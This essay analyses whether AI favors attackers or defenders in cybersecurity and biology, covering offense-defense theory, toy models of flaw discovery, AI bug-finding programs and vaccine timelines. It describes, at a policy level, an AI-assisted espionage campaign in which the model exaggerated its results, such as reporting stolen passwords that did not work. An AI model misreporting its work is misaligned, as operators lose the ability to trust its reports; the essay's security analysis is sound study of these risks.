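Some of the evidence for this position is already old. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found language models gave little help with biological attacks beyond what the internet offers, but those studies covered the models of early 2024. A model that can work out why a particular experiment failed offers help that a search engine does not, unlike one that only repeats public facts. Kapoor and colleagues also based their low estimate of the risk from automated flaw-finding on the assumption that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved.

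Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in a single evaluation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Scaling Intelligence*. Firefox's own developers ran the evaluation, an example of how wide access is supposed to help defenders. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the new models have sped up the discovery of flaws without speeding up their repair. The optimistic view holds in cybersecurity only if repair catches up, even in organizations with no security staff, before attackers can use comparable models.

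The need for materials and equipment depends less on how capable models are, since even a very capable model cannot give anyone a laboratory. Amodei raises the possibility that a model could find a route that needs only common supplies, which would weaken this obstacle. Testing today's models cannot rule that out. The need for hands-on skill could last a long time or shrink quickly, depending on how well a model can coach a beginner through mistakes.

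Critics of Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* often attack its claim that society will adopt AI slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, among other claims. If the critics are right about adoption, that most weakens the paper's argument about jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their view of misuse rests on the offense-defense balance and on society's ability to build defenses, not on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change its habits.

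How fast AI capabilities spread still matters, because defenses take time to strengthen. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most and conclude that governments should spend those months strengthening defenses. A mail filter can adapt in that time, but a hospital may need years to replace its computers. If governments do not invest, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to end up imposing harsher, less effective controls.

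## What the offense-defense balance means and how to measure it

Amodei and the signatories of the open-weights letter disagree about who gains when attackers and defenders both get better AI. Researchers discuss this question in terms of the "offense-defense balance", a phrase borrowed from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attacking is easier than defending, countries feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. Twenty years later Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher ratio is better for the defender. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the ratio is three.

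Theorists cared about the ratio because they thought it helped to predict war. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) tested claims of this kind in *Offense-Defense Theory* with statistical models of wars and smaller military disputes, and their results cast doubt on the theory. This matters less for misuse because the theory is about governments that weigh their chances before attacking, while the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would attack even at great cost to themselves.

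Later writers applied the term to cyberattacks and then to AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a balance exists only for a particular goal, form of conflict and set of actors. It might be easy to steal a rival's emails and hard to shut down its power grid, so any overall cyber balance is an average over very different goals.

### Five meanings and a case where they conflict

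People also disagree about what the balance is a balance of. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguishes several meanings:

- **Cost.** How much attackers spend compared with defenders. Some people infer that offense has the advantage because defensive spending is larger. But estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of up to a million.
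- **Likelihood of attack.** How strong the incentive to attack is, which was the original concern of the theory.
- **Damage.** How much harm attacks do. Cyberattacks have cost a lot of money, but many scholars think their military effects have been small and reversible.
- **Coercion.** How much influence an attacker gains by threatening. A small country might threaten the many digital targets of a richer one.
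- **Difficulty.** How much trouble defense causes in ordinary life. Lohn's example is having to remember thirty passwords.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same situation. Suppose a criminal group can shut down a city's water system whenever it likes, and the city knows it. The city pays the group every year and takes its convenient remote controls offline. Nobody attacks and nothing breaks, so counting attacks or damage would suggest that the defense is working. But the group gets its money and the city has lost a useful service, so judged by coercion and difficulty, the attacker has won. If AI makes offense very easy, Lohn expects that attackers would have less need to attack, because the threat would be enough, and that defenders would stop offering services that would be catastrophic to lose.

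Likelihood and damage can also move in opposite directions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quicker, smaller and cheaper. States do worst when the advantage is moderate, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a forum post, objects to using the long-run rate of deaths in conflict as a measure of the balance, because a low rate could mean either that defenses are good or that few people wanted to fight.

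The cost and damage meanings of the offense-defense balance matter most for estimating expected deaths, while coercion hardly affects the estimate. Someone could correctly predict that AI misuse will cause few deaths and still miss a large transfer of power to people who make threats.

### Why more spending can help attackers and then defenders

A single ratio also assumes that the total amount of spending doesn't matter, so if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million should beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this assumption is often wrong. For example, if a country builds a wall along half its border, an attacker can walk around it. If the country spends twice as much and covers the whole border, the wall becomes much more than twice as useful.

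A function, F(A, D), can replace the ratio as a measure of the offense-defense balance. It gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. One way to use it is to find the smallest attacking investment that achieves a given level of success, then divide the defender's investment by that amount. Another is to fix the ratio of the two investments, for example at equal spending, and see how well the attacker does. Repeating either measurement at higher values of D shows whether the attacker's position improves or gets worse.

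Their main cyber example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The left-hand factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With 50 flaws and equal effort, if each side finds 5, the attacker expects 4.5 zero-days. If each finds 25, the attacker expects 12.5. If each finds 45, the number falls back to 4.5, and if each finds all 50, it is zero. At low effort the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker new zero-days. At high effort the defender has found most of the flaws that the attacker finds, which makes them useless to the attacker. Garfinkel and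 Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where small armies leave gaps for an attacker to break through and large ones can hold the entire front. In general, they show that four conditions together are enough to produce it:

1. A defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop an attack there.
2. With enough investment, a defender can fully cover every point.
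3. At some lower investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real harm if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably violates the condition that a defender can cover every point. In a simple model where the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, or 25 out of 100 and 250 out of 1,000. Building more missiles and interceptors in the same proportion therefore only helps the attacker, unless the defender could fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

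Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better AI tools as an increase in both attackers' and defenders' investment. If they are right, the same improvement in AI can favor attackers on one system and defenders on another, depending on how thoroughly each side has already searched the system for vulnerabilities.

### A toy model

The next calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. It differs slightly from theirs because it gives the probability that the attacker has at least one usable flaw. Suppose a system has 50 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p). The probability that at least one of the 50 flaws is usable is therefore 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^50.

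| Chance p that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker knows | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 50% | 12.5 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

The table is symmetrical, so the defender is no safer when both sides find 90% of the flaws than when both find 10%. The attacker's chance of success doesn't fall back below half until each side finds about 98.6% of them. So even if defenders win in the long run, the period before that could be long and dangerous, and better AI could make things worse for most of that time.

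The model assumes that a single flaw is enough for an attack, which favors the attacker. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that some attacks need several. If the attacker needs two flaws, the 39% in the table drops to about 9%. The model's other assumptions mostly favor the defender.

The offensive-then-defensive pattern assumes equal effort, so a defender that doesn't spend more when the attacker does can't rely on it. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws and the attacker only 10%, the attacker's chance of getting in is about 5%. If the defender finds 10% and the attacker 99%, the attacker almost certainly gets in. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are in the second position. These "trailing-edge organizations" have old software and few security staff, and have invested little because they don't expect anyone to bother attacking them. Only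 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

Proliferation can make this assumption false even when the defender is careful. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws, and 20 attackers instead of one each independently find 10%, the chance that at least one attacker has a usable flaw rises from 5% to about 36%. So the number of attackers affects the balance itself, and estimating the two separately may understate the risk.

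The model assumes instant patching, meaning that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If each flaw the defender finds instead has a 10% chance of staying open long enough for the attacker to use it, the attacker has a 99.5% chance of getting in even when both sides find every flaw. The defender's eventual advantage then disappears. Using their own models, Lohn and Jackson (2022) reached the related conclusion in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* that automatically writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) helps attackers more than automatically writing patches helps defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either.

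Timing also matters before patching begins. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair, and then both sides race to find a flaw, each at a steady average rate. The attacker's chance of finding the flaw first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so if AI makes both sides three times as fast, this chance stays the same and the race ends sooner. The model treats repair after a break-in as a separate rate, so a defender can also reduce harm by shortening break-ins it fails to prevent. But speeding up one stage may not be enough. In a numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up both sides and patching gets faster, but the defenders' discovery of flaws becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited.

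Real software has no fixed stock of flaws because it changes constantly, and Murphy and Stone point out that even security fixes can introduce new ones. Suppose updates add five flaws a month and each side independently finds 99% of them. The chance that the attacker finds at least one new flaw the defender missed is about 5% in any month, but about 45% over a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defense is favored in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them.

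**Independent searching.** Defenders benefit if they tend to find the same flaws as attackers, because they can then fix the flaws that attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than people do. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten AI models on 95 known flaws. Four attempts by the best single model found 65 of them, and one attempt by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average, so much of what the models find overlaps. But in 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw at least once in four identical attempts, it missed that flaw in at least one other attempt. An attacker and a defender using the same model would therefore still find somewhat different flaws. The true overlap is probably smaller than the benchmark suggests, because it includes only flaws that some AI had already found.

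Overlap also depends on both sides having comparable models. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts each at six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. The best model found three, another found one and the third found none. Six flaws is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with defenders often missing flaws that an attacker with a stronger model can find.

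### When publishing helps defenders

A developer deciding whether to publish a model or method faces a related problem, because publication gives it to both attackers and defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask which side gains more. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually publish it after giving the software maker time to fix it.

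Publishing research does little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or who couldn't use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, a good fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

Software does well on these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody may be able to make a vaccine, as is still the case with HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude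 that openness probably does less for security in AI research than in computer security. Their favorable view of software depends on quick patching, though, so publishing software flaws will become riskier if AI finds them faster than people can repair them.

They also address the problem that looking only at marginal risk can miss a gradual buildup of risk. They think researchers shouldn't justify publishing something by saying that someone else would soon publish it, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for a field with shared norms, but less convincing for a single company whose competitors will publish anyway.

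Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security, so their framework can't settle whether a release is good overall. Corsi and colleagues have a broader scheme, in which the defended party is society as a whole. They list six things that influence whether an AI system mostly threatens or protects it:

- what the system can do, in breadth and in depth
- who can get access to it, and on what terms
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its abilities to another system
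- how it spreads, including how its developer releases it
- what safeguards it has
- the social and technical setting, including regulation and international tensions

Corsi and colleagues regard AI as generally neutral between attack and defense, but they think offensive uses are often easier to develop because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. The list is a useful reminder of what to look at, but it doesn't weight its six items, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit. Treating society as a single defender also hides the gap between a large technology company and a small hospital.

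### What one could measure

A good indicator would track something that should move if the balance moves. These are some candidates for cybersecurity and biology:

| Question | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What does attacking cost? | Cost of finding a new, usable flaw in well-maintained software | Time and money people need to complete harmless stand-in tasks, with and without AI |
| How much can defenders cover? | Share of the flaws attackers use that defenders already knew about | Share of plausible pathogens that existing vaccines, drugs or air filters would work against |
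| How fast can defenders respond? | Days from discovery of a flaw until most machines have the fix | Days from the first infections to detection, and from detection to mass vaccination |
| Who is left out? | Share of small organizations that install fixes within two weeks | Share of people who would get protection in the first months |
| How bad is a success? | Money lost and length of disruption per break-in | Deaths per outbreak |

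The cyber column is easier to fill in because researchers can attack copies of real software. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) ran seven AI models on 12 parts of Windows. The best found 116 different flaws, and the three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. The DeepSeek model was the cheapest, at $11 per flaw. Results like these show how fast finding flaws is getting cheaper, but they are little evidence about the balance on their own, because finding flaws gets cheaper for defenders too. Measuring the balance would also require the cost of fixing a flaw on every machine that has it.

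The offense-defense balance depends on organizations as much as on technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites cybersecurity scholar Rebecca Slayton for the view that the balance depends on the cost of creating and managing organizational capability, which is higher for some actors than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one reason why defenders may face higher costs. There are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools, so defenders find it hard to adopt them in sectors where reliability is essential, while attackers face no such constraint.

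Most of the direct evidence in biology will be about defenses, because researchers can only infer from harmless tasks how many resources an attack would require. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work. The most uncertain condition is whether a defender can cover every point of attack. Developing a vaccine for each possible pathogen seems infeasible, but a measure that works against all airborne pathogens might come close to full coverage.

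Lohn doubts that anyone should try to combine all this into one verdict, even for cybersecurity alone. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and considered how AI would affect each. The paper concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, and that people care about too many different outcomes for one balance to capture. Lohn thinks it more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance, and how technology and policy can push it toward defense.

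This is a good reason to distrust general claims that AI favors attackers or defenders, but narrower claims can still be right. For example, ransomware attacks on small hospitals might get easier in the same year that theft from large banks gets harder. An estimate of misuse risk can use both findings as long as it calculates the two risks separately.

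## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders in cybersecurity

An intrusion usually begins with a software flaw or a stolen password, and it does serious damage only if the intruder completes several more steps before anyone stops them. AI can help both sides at almost every stage. By late 2026 it had made software flaws much easier to find, but people still needed a long time to check the reported flaws, release fixes and install them.

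### Where each side gains

Defenders have better access to their own code, so they can look for flaws before customers get the product. Murphy and Stone recount that Google's AI found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before release.

Software that experts have studied for decades still contains flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

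Writing the fix can be easy. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), developers needed a four-line change to repair a serious flaw that had been in Linux, the operating system most servers run, for years. But maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, also have to confirm that a reported flaw is real and that the fix won't break anything else. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. AI can draft fixes for them, but it can also produce many more reports for them to read.

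Users then have to install the fix. The Linux developers released a fix in mid-October 2026, but on October 31 Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main Linux distributors, still listed their versions as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw scanning that looked like someone searching for the flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation by November 6.

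A published fix also shows attackers what was wrong. Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks on systems without the fix, and to help attackers find similar flaws in the same software, so that one fix no longer stops them. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing the flaw's details, so that users have time to update. That delay gives less protection if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

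An attacker may need only one flaw to get in, but the defender has a better chance once the intruder is inside, because noticing a single step may be enough to catch them. An intruder typically has to gain more control of the first machine, move to others, find something worth stealing, and take it. If an attack has 32 steps and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the intruder finishes unnoticed about 19% of the time. If the defender's chance is 10% per step, that falls to about 3%.

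An alarm helps defenders stop an attack only if it comes early enough for them to respond. Murphy and Stone cite a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data in a tiny fraction of the time similar attacks used to take. If an intruder finishes in an hour, a security team that takes a day to investigate an alert won't stop the theft. Defenders can also use AI to respond faster. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, describes a bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account.

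AI also increases the amount of code that needs defending. Murphy and Stone quote Lohn's forecast of "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Anthropic expects that models like Mythos will eventually let developers catch flaws before they release software, which would make the added code easier to defend. The outcome may depend on which developers check their code. A large software company has good reason to scan everything it ships, but a small firm that asks a chatbot to write its booking system may never think to do so.

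### Why slow organizations may lose while the best defended gain

Murphy and Stone think that poorly defended companies, which they call trailing-edge, have so far mostly been right to expect few attacks, and that AI will change this. An attack used to take hours of skilled work, and few people had the skills. Many who had them could earn a good living legally, and criminals had some reason to fear arrest. Attackers therefore couldn't get to every vulnerable company, and one with poor security could go years without a serious incident.

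Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 worth of skilled labor, succeeds one time in ten, and brings in $20,000 when it does. The average return is $2,000, so a profit-seeking criminal would leave the firm alone. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $500 and the firm's defenses stay the same, the attack makes an average profit of $1,500 and becomes worth attempting.

Murphy and Stone think AI will also help unskilled people carry out attacks and will make attackers harder to trace. Investigators identify attacking groups partly by the tools they reuse and the hours they work, but an AI agent can write new tools and work around the clock.

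The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how organizations fail even when a fix exists. The malware locked hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom to unlock them. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The attack also shows that damage can far exceed what the attacker earns, since it caused more than $4 billion in losses while victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

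Equifax, a company that keeps credit records, learned in March 2017 that its software needed an urgent security fix. Its staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the attack. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems, but Equifax hadn't acted on it.

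The best-defended companies employ security researchers and can turn a new technique into a working defense fairly quickly. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025, but the money is spread very unevenly. In a UK government survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Companies also tend to increase security spending after an attack, which is too late to prevent it.

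The damage could be less than this because large vendors help protect smaller firms. When Microsoft or Apple finds a flaw, the fix often installs itself, and firms that move their systems to a large cloud provider get some of its protection. Murphy and Stone reply that many firms also run their own software and equipment that no large vendor maintains. Criminals may also hold back because a very damaging attack would provoke governments. Murphy and Stone doubt that a larger and more scattered group of attackers would be as restrained, and they add that attackers misjudge the damage they will cause, as the group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline apparently did when it caused fuel shortages.

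Surveys support the claim that many organizations are badly defended. It is less certain how much AI will lower the cost of a whole attack. An extortionist still has to negotiate with the victim and launder the money, and cheaper hacking may not make either step much cheaper. So if breaking in became ten times cheaper, the number of attacks might rise much less than tenfold.

### What models can do in a simulated network

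The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses two simulated networks called cyber ranges. On one of them, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. This is a harder and more realistic test than finding a single flaw, because the model has to plan over a long period and use what it learned in earlier steps. In its May update, Anthropic reported the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges.

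A single complete run shows that a model can carry out the whole attack, but gives little evidence of how reliably. A criminal may not need reliability when attempts are cheap and there are many targets. An agent that succeeds one time in ten needs about ten tries per success on average.

The test also has no active defenders. Nobody on the simulated network investigates alerts or shuts down compromised accounts, so a model that acts conspicuously at step nine can still continue to step ten. In the earlier calculation, a 10% chance of detection at each of 32 steps stopped about 97% of attacks. A real security team might do better or worse, but results from an undefended network can't show how a model would perform against a defended one. They are more informative about poorly staffed organizations, which may not be watching their networks either.

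Writing about the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complained that Anthropic expects people to trust figures whose details it won't release. If he is right that other models are just as good, restricting access to Mythos would give defenders little extra time.

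### How many flaws defenders find and fix

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency DARPA, ended in 2025. Teams built automated systems to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software. The systems found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%, or about four-fifths of those they found.

The result was encouraging for defenders, but the competition left out some of the slowest work. The organizers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could score reports quickly. Patches counted without a busy volunteer reading them, and no one had to install them on thousands of machines.

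In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large companies and more than 40 other organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. By May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

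CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives Anthropic's later figures, published in October. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, defenders had released more than 9,300 patches by then, or about one for every fourteen flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws. The partner figures came from only 33 organizations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these numbers.

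Anthropic publishes more detail about its own search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for November 2, covering the previous year and all of its models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (3,225 of them without outside review) | 5,087 |
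| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The first row includes guesses that nobody has checked, so dividing the fixes by it gives a misleading figure of less than 2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that the model produced. "Fixed" means that the maintainers released a repaired version, but many users may still be running the old one.

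Part of the delay comes from Anthropic, which says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they haven't yet had the capacity to report. Maintainers are also overloaded, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to fix on average, so the total wait included time in the queue as well as the repair. In June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

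Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to make the changes. Anthropic says that business customers used an earlier public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has been the most persistent critic of Glasswing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes because it uses a public list of individual findings instead of Anthropic's summary. That list gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's count rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic's count includes fixes that maintainers released without announcing them, so it may be more accurate, but it is harder to verify. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

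The dispute over quality matters more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws. They rated six low in severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real can still be correct, because it counts real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

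If many of these findings are trivial, defenders have gained less from Glasswing than Anthropic's totals suggest. But attackers who run the same kind of search would also get many useless results, so VulnCheck's criticism should reduce estimates of the danger as well as the benefit. Attackers do have an advantage in sorting the results, because they can try a flaw on a target and move on if it fails, while a maintainer has to read the report.

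More than 1,650 of the 7,349 findings on the public list were duplicates. If other people found most of the duplicates independently, an attacker could also find some of the flaws in Anthropic's reports while the reports wait in a queue.

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shows how cheap it has become to find software flaws. According to Hackaday, a run in October produced 2,300 possible flaws and 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit. A hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one such exploit. An attacker could use these exploits only after gaining limited access to a machine some other way.

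During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel flaws of the same kind. If each of OpenAI's exploits uses a separate flaw, fixing all 948 at that pace would take about three months, even if nobody found any more. OpenAI says it is submitting patches along with its reports, which should speed up the fixes.

Some companies are working to fix old software. IBM and Red Hat say they have found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), they rewrite each fix to fit the older versions that companies still run, so a company can install it without upgrading everything else. Many organizations that are slow to update need fixes like this. But the program's customers can get fixes before other users, and neither company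 has published the names of the libraries or the severity of the flaws.

### What attackers have done so far

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which its models did 80–90% of the work, is one of the clearest cases of AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers mostly used ordinary, publicly available hacking tools. They had to check the model's output because it sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. These details come from Anthropic, which had access to the accounts but also has a commercial interest in being seen to catch attackers.

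This case fits Murphy and Stone's argument better than the fear that AI will uncover a huge number of unknown flaws. If attackers already know of more weaknesses than they have time to exploit, extra labor helps them far more than new weaknesses would. AI apparently let this group work on many targets at once with few people. But the group was state-backed and could presumably have hired more hackers, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI would let an amateur do the same.

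So far, there are few known attacks on flaws that AI found. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic in the seven months after Glasswing began, about 0.5% of the 93,450 flaws published in 2026 up to early November. It knew of attacks on only two of the 442. The low number of attacks is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, as Glasswing intended, or attackers may have used some without anyone noticing.

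Predictions for the near future are more pessimistic. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that the current situation favors attackers and may do so for some time. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP similarly expect attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than organizations can patch them, and warn that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

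Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are too rough to show whether losses have risen, as one might expect if attackers were already winning. Anthropic put the worldwide cost at perhaps $500 billion a year and said this was hard to estimate. WannaCry's $4 billion in losses would be less than 1% of that, so an attack of that size could happen every year without clearly changing the total. Losses could also stay flat because defenders were spending far more to prevent a rise, and that spending would also be a cost of AI-assisted attacks.

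The time between a fix and the first attacks is probably a better indicator. In 2017, WannaCry began two months after Microsoft's fix, and the attack on Equifax began about two months after the public warning. In 2026, Hutchins saw what looked like scanning for the Linux flaw within weeks of its fix. One case can't establish a trend, and scanning for a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. But Equifax left one application unpatched despite having two months' warning and a staffed security department. A school or small hospital with a few weeks and no security staff would probably do worse.

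If Murphy and Stone are right, the increase should appear first in break-ins at small organizations, through flaws that already have fixes. Some victims will pay without reporting the break-in, so the increase may appear late in published figures.

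## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders in biology

Many biosecurity researchers think biology favors attackers because vaccines are slow to test and hard to distribute. Microsoft can send a security fix to a billion computers at almost no extra cost. A vaccine is the closest equivalent in biology, but somebody has to make, ship and inject a separate dose for every person. Companies also have to test it on volunteers first, which takes months, while the disease keeps spreading. Researchers disagree more about what AI changes.

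### Why many researchers think attackers have the advantage

Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, who compare attackers and defenders in five ways. Four favor the attacker:

- **Speed.** A pathogen multiplies once someone releases it, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, and much of that cost never ends.
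- **Choice.** More than 1,500 known pathogens infect people, and engineers could make others. An attacker needs only one and decides when and where to use it.
- **Tolerance for failure.** An attacker whose experiment fails can try again, but one failure of defense could be a global catastrophe.

The fifth comparison favors defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to scientific knowledge, while attackers have to work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues think this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

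Some of these points are weaker than they seem. The cost comparison is between one attack and protecting everyone, but much of the protective spending also helps against flu and other natural epidemics. Attackers also risk getting caught when they fail. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of leading the police to the attacker. Even with no limit on attempts, the attacker succeeds only about 21% of the time.

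The speed argument is harder to answer. Kevin Esvelt, a biochemist who co-founded the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, made it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. Vaccine developers hope to get new vaccines approved in 100 days, but he thinks that would still be much too slow for a deliberate attack. A much deadlier disease might spread more slowly than omicron, because people would take more trouble to avoid one another. But staying home for many months does a lot of harm itself, and nurses and power station workers can't do it.

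Newer technology has shortened only part of the wait for a vaccine. War on the Rocks (2026) argues for mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a protein that alerts the immune system. Scientists can design the mRNA code within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, but the first COVID-19 vaccines still took about eleven months from the published sequence to approval.

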